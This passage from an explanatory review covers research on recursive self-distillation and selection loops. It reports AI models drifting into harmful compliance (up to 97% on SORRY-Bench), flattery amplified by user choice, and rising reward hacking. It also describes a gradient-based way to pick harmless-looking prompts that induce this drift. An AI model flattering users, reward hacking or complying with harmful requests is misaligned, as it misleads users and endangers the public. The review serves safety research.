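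The study also compared chains started from natural text with chains started from artificially regular text. A score for how consistently sentence structure matched meaning fell from 0.41 to 0.31 in the first set and from 0.52 to 0.33 in the second. This supports the prediction that the starting data stops mattering, at least for this measure. The study did not cover dispositions such as flattery or refusal.

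### Choosing which outputs to keep

Filtering can overcome the influence of the prior. In Ren and colleagues' theory, if a filter rules out some hypotheses, the chain ends at a peak among those that remain. In Guo, Wu and Yiu's experiment, keeping the 70% of passages that another model rated best held the sentence-structure score at 0.48. Keeping a random 70% gave 0.33, the same as or close to the results without a filter, so it mattered which passages were kept, not just how many.

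The filter can also favour an unwanted trait. According to Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, earlier work showed that repeated selection by users moves a model towards the answers they like best. Suppose a model flatters at rate p, and users choose between two of its answers to the same prompt. If they prefer the flattering answer 60% of the time when the two differ, the rate among the chosen answers is

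p + 0.2 · p(1−p).

If each new model learns exactly that rate, flattery rises from 10% to 11.8% after one round and to 43% after ten. So a preference that seems harmless in one round can have a large effect over many.

Zhang and colleagues also show that when models learn from each other's outputs, selecting better answers for one model can eventually make it worse, because the selection changes the data that the other produces. With enough real data in every round, their system settles at a stable point, but that point need not be better aligned.

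### One safety edit or several

None of these experiments applied a safety edit, so they can't show how much of a flaw survives one. They suggest that a single round of plain imitation usually doesn't amplify a trait much. But the gender-bias results indicate that one round can still strengthen a bias the model already has, particularly if its sampling settings favour common answers. A developer could check for this by comparing the bias in the replay data with the bias in the model's full probabilities.

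In a series of edits, the replay can come from the original model or from the latest one. By the earlier formula, one edit with equal weights halves Mistral's harmful compliance from 52% to 26%. If the developer reuses the original model's replay, further edits leave the rate at 26%, because the target never changes. If the latest model writes new replay each time, the rate halves with every edit, to 13% and then 6.5%. But this second approach trains each model on the previous one's outputs, so rare good behaviour can disappear along with the harmful compliance.

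A developer could combine the two by keeping a fixed, checked set of replay examples for rare but important behaviour, such as refusing unusual but dangerous requests, and refreshing the rest. This works only if the refreshed answers don't push the model in a bad direction. Instructions in the teacher's prompt can make them do so, even towards complying with harmful requests.

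## Repeated self-distillation that made safe models comply with harmful requests

A model can be trained on answers it gave when its prompt contained something extra, such as a comment from a user. It then learns to answer as if the comment were always there. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) found that repeating this with a harmless comment can gradually make a model comply with most harmful requests, an effect the paper calls progressive misalignment.

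### The training loop

The method is similar to the self-distillation that Shenfeld and colleagues used to teach new skills, but a short cue f, such as the word "Excellent", replaces the expert's demonstration. In the off-policy version, the current model answers a request x with the cue in its prompt. Training then makes the model more likely to give the same answer without the cue. For an answer y, the loss is

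L_off = Σ_t KL(P_teacher(· | x, f, y_<t) ‖ P_new(· | x, y_<t)),

where y_<t is the answer up to token t. The teacher is the current model with the cue in its prompt. Each update treats the teacher's probabilities as fixed, because otherwise the model could reduce the loss by learning to ignore the cue.

The on-policy version works like SDPO, the method of Hübotter and colleagues. The model answers without the cue, which then takes the place of the feedback, and the direction of the divergence is reversed:

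L_on = Σ_t KL(P_new(· | x, y_<t) ‖ P_teacher(· | x, f, y_<t)).

After every update, the changed model becomes the teacher for the next one.

The main experiments used only 20 harmful requests, on topics such as weapons, violence and hacking, and supplied no harmful answers for the models to imitate. Qwen3 14B and Phi-4 14B initially answered every request with a refusal or a safe response. Each update used one request and one newly written answer, so a full pass took 20 updates.

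### The rise in harmful compliance

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the models on two sets of new requests. A judge model classified each answer to the 440 SORRY-Bench requests as complying or refusing, and scored how harmful each answer to the 313 StrongREJECT requests was.

Off-policy training with the cue "Excellent" raised compliance on SORRY-Bench from 26% to 94% for Phi-4 and from 31% to 97% for Qwen3. An unrelated cue, "I like Owls", raised Phi-4's compliance to 89%. On-policy training had a smaller effect. Compliance reached between 47% and 57% with "Excellent", and 73% for Qwen3 with the owl cue. The control cue, "Do not help with my request", lowered compliance or left it about the same.

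Scores on school mathematics and on following precise instructions did not fall, so a developer who checked only those abilities would have missed the change.

These figures come from roughly the worst point of each run. The researchers saved the model after each pass and chose the version with the highest combined harmfulness on a set of validation questions, excluding any that gave broken answers more than 5% of the time. With "Excellent", the chosen off-policy models had trained for 120 updates (Qwen3) and 80 (Phi-4), compared with 1,000 and 600 for the on-policy models. With enough further training, the models produced nonsense or repeated the cue, a form of model collapse.

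Before self-distillation, the models handled the 20 training requests safely but already complied with more than a quarter of the requests in SORRY-Bench, so the training at least partly strengthened a disposition they already had.

In a more realistic version, Qwen3-8B played a user who was either enthusiastic or practical. This user praised each answer in the on-policy runs, and in the off-policy runs it stated a preference beforehand, such as for clear explanations. It was instructed to accept refusals and never push for compliance. Qwen3 14B's compliance still rose from 31% to as much as 64% off-policy and 55% on-policy. Because the on-policy user had to be positive about everything, it also praised harmful answers once they appeared.

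### Training on harmless requests

To find out whether the training requests had to be harmful, Abdel Sadek and colleagues searched for harmless ones that would have the same effect. They started with pairs of answers to harmful requests. In each pair, the compliant answer y⁺ came from one of the models they had already misaligned, and the safe answer y⁻ came from the original model. They defined

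J = average of [log P(y⁺ | x)/|y⁺| − log P(y⁻ | x)/|y⁻|],

where |y| is the answer's length in tokens. J grows as the model comes to favour compliance. For each harmless prompt, they calculated the weight change Δθ that one self-distillation update would cause, and scored the prompt by ∇J · Δθ, an estimate of how much the update would raise J. They trained on the highest-scoring prompts and recalculated the scores every 20 updates.

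The table shows compliance on SORRY-Bench after training with "Excellent" on these prompts, on the lowest-scoring prompts, and on mixtures of harmful requests and ordinary harmless questions.

| Training prompts | Qwen3: off-policy / on-policy (%) | Phi-4: off-policy / on-policy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31 / 31 | 26 / 26 |
| 15 harmful, 5 harmless | 88 / 49 | 99 / 79 |
| 10 harmful, 10 harmless | 84 / 48 | 94 / 98 |
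| 5 harmful, 15 harmless | 72 / 14 | 90 / 75 |
| Highest-scoring harmless prompts | 83 / 53 | 70 / 70 |
| 20 lowest-scoring harmless prompts | 28 / 23 | 55 / 47 |

Adding harmless questions therefore gave little protection. The one clear exception was Qwen3 trained on-policy with five harmful requests, whose compliance fell below its starting value. Each mixture result comes from a single trained model.

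A developer would be unlikely to choose the highest-scoring prompts by accident, since finding them required a misaligned model and harmful requests from SORRY-Bench itself. The effect was also smaller on the other test, StrongREJECT, where Qwen3's off-policy score rose only from about 11% to 24%. Many of its new answers may therefore have given little harmful help even though they didn't refuse.

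The researchers report that randomly generated harmless prompts did not cause misalignment in preliminary tests, but they give no figures. The last row of the table makes this doubtful for Phi-4, whose compliance roughly doubled even with the prompts that seemed least likely to cause harm.

### Larger models

The researchers also trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, using the off-policy method and "Excellent". Harmful compliance increased more in larger models. The smallest model became slightly safer, while the largest model's harmful compliance rose by 64 percentage points on SORRY-Bench and 65 on StrongREJECT.

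They suggest that a cue in the prompt changes a larger model's probabilities more, which gives the student a stronger signal. Hübotter and colleagues offered a similar explanation for why SDPO's advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning grew with model size. The smaller models also started out more compliant and had less room to get worse, which may explain part of the trend. And in the main experiment, the 14-billion-parameter model's SORRY-Bench score rose 66 points, about as much as the 32-billion-parameter model's.

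Model size doesn't affect every disposition in the same way. When Africa and Mani trained flawed 70-billion-parameter models on selected samples of their own answers, reward hacking rose in all ten runs, by an average of 23 points, although it had usually fallen in smaller models. Emergent misalignment fell in all ten, by an average of 22 points.

### How small changes could add up

Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that the cue slightly changes the probabilities of an answer's first few tokens, and that each update builds on the last. They found that the divergence between the original and trained Qwen3 models grew with each pass and was concentrated in those tokens. This fits the finding that safety training mainly affects how an answer opens.

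Small changes at each update could raise compliance from 31% to 97%. If average compliance is treated as a single probability, that rise multiplies the odds of complying by about 72. Over 120 updates, the odds would need to rise by only 3.6% each time.

This explanation is incomplete, however, because compliance stayed about the same or fell when the researchers added the cues to the original models' prompts. Repeating a zero or negative effect can't produce a rise, so it must be that either the cue's effect changed as the model changed or the updates had side effects on other requests.

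The early updates may replace standard refusals with other safe openings, which can lead more easily into compliance. Several of Phi-4's original answers already began by offering help before turning to a harmless version of the topic. The researchers did not test this explanation, and they did not determine which properties of a cue make it dangerous.

### Why a frozen teacher behaves differently

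Two control experiments separate this effect from ordinary self-generated replay. Harmful compliance fell slightly when the researchers fine-tuned the original models on the safe answers that the first teacher had written to the 20 requests. It did not rise when they used the off-policy loss but kept the teacher frozen.

Replay from a frozen teacher always pulls the new model back towards the old one. In the recursive method, the target is the current model's behaviour with a cue, so once the model has drifted, nothing in the loss refers to the original. Repeated DPO had a similar effect in Roe and colleagues' experiments, where some traits grew when each round continued from the previous weights.

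Like Shenfeld and colleagues, Hübotter and colleagues found that training was unstable when the teacher always had the student's latest weights. In their coding experiments, accuracy peaked at 36.1% with such a teacher and at 49.3% with one whose weights followed the student's slowly. Developers therefore already have a reason to avoid the set-up that caused progressive misalignment. But a slow-moving teacher might only delay the misalignment, because it too eventually drifts away from the original model.

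Adding replay from the original model could limit the drift, though nobody has tested this combination. Suppose each update raises the log-odds of compliance by d, while replay removes a fraction k of their rise since the start. The two effects balance when the log-odds have risen by d/k. With the 3.6% increase per update from the earlier example and k = 0.1, compliance would level off at about 39% instead of reaching 97%.

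Self-distillation with a frozen teacher can also make a model safer if the teacher's extra context encourages safe behavior. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, gave the teacher one instruction to encourage refusal when a request was harmful and another to encourage a helpful answer when it was harmless. The student trained on-policy without either instruction.

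To choose the instruction for harmful requests, they measured how often each of 30 candidates turned an unsafe answer from the original model into a safe one. They then trained three models with three of these instructions, whose success rates ranged from 9% to 78%. In each model, instructions with higher success rates led to fewer harmful answers after training, without a corresponding rise in over-refusal.

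Here too, the largest differences between teacher and student were in the first ten or so tokens of the answer. A correction can therefore be concentrated in the early tokens, just as a drift towards compliance can. But Fu and colleagues froze the teacher and also chose its context for safety, so their results don't show how much each choice contributed.

### Plain self-distillation of a misaligned model

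Self-distillation can also work without any cue. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had models write one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems, then fine-tuned each model on its own solutions without checking whether the solutions worked. This raised a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's accuracy on new problems from 42.4% to 55.3%.

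Students in a 2026 Stanford course applied this method to emergent misalignment for a class project. They made Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct misaligned by training a very small LoRA adapter on bad medical advice. In each of ten rounds, they had the latest model answer 1,024 medical prompts, then trained it on its unfiltered answers. They then asked the model eight open-ended questions, 50 times each. For this test, they multiplied the adapter's effect by five to make the misalignment more visible.

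The share of misaligned answers fell from 17.5% to 13.5%, and the average alignment score rose from 55 to 63 out of 100. Changing the adapter by the same amount in three random directions left the share between 16.5% and 17.5%, so the improvement probably depended on the direction of the change.

In a second experiment, the students built the misalignment into the base model at two strengths and trained a new adapter on top. At normal strength, misaligned answers fell from 10.2% to 5.8%, and multiplying the new adapter's effect by 20 during testing reduced them further, to 0.5%. At five times the normal strength, misaligned answers rose from 15.2% to 19.0%, and the average alignment score barely changed.

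These results are weak evidence because they come from a course report on one model, with one training run per condition and one judge. With 400 answers per test, the difference between two rates has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so both the fall from 17.5% and the rise from 15.2% could be due to chance. The two starting models are mathematically equivalent, yet their measured rates differ by 2.3 points.

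### What truncated sampling removes

The students attribute their results to how they sampled the answers. They used a temperature of 1.6, which makes unlikely tokens more likely, then kept only the 20 most likely tokens at each position and applied nucleus sampling with a limit of 80%.

Let S be the set of tokens that survive this truncation and q their probabilities in the samples. If K is the total probability the new model gives to S, the training loss at that position is

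−log K + KL(q ‖ P_new(· | S)) + a constant.

The first term pushes the probability of every token outside S towards zero. The second makes the probabilities inside S match those in the samples. Zhang and colleagues use a more detailed version of this formula to explain their coding results. Truncation removes the unlikely mistakes where only one token is correct, while a high temperature keeps the alternatives available where several would work.

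The same process could remove an unwanted disposition or strengthen it. Suppose the first token decides whether the model behaves or misbehaves, and the model misbehaves with probability p. If p is 5%, a temperature of 1.6 raises it to 14% by the earlier formula. The good token then holds the other 86%, which exceeds the 80% limit on its own, so truncation removes misbehaviour entirely. If p is 20%, both tokens survive and the target for misbehaviour rises to 30%. The threshold between these two outcomes is just under 10%. If p is 95%, truncation removes the good behaviour instead.

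The students looked for this pattern in a question about inviting historical figures to dinner. They supplied the start of an answer and measured the probability that the next token would begin the name of a dictator or of someone harmless, such as a scientist. At normal strength, the dictators' names on their list had a combined probability of 0.23%, compared with 35.5% for the harmless names. At five times the strength, the figures were 1.58% and 12.2%. The students conclude that stronger misalignment had made the dictators' names likely enough that truncation no longer removed them.

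The students' figures don't show whether the dictators' names ranked in the top 20. In the stronger model, the listed names accounted for only about 14% of the total probability, and the most likely dictator's name had 0.59%, so many unlisted tokens could have ranked above it. The students predict that stricter truncation would help the severely misaligned model, but they did not try it.

Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, is the strictest form of truncation. If truncation alone explained the recovery, training on greedy answers should remove most misbehaviour that is less likely than good behaviour. In Africa and Mani's control experiment, however, training on unfiltered greedy answers lowered emergent misalignment by only 0.8 points from an average of about 18%. Truncation may therefore help much less in practice than the simple calculation suggests.
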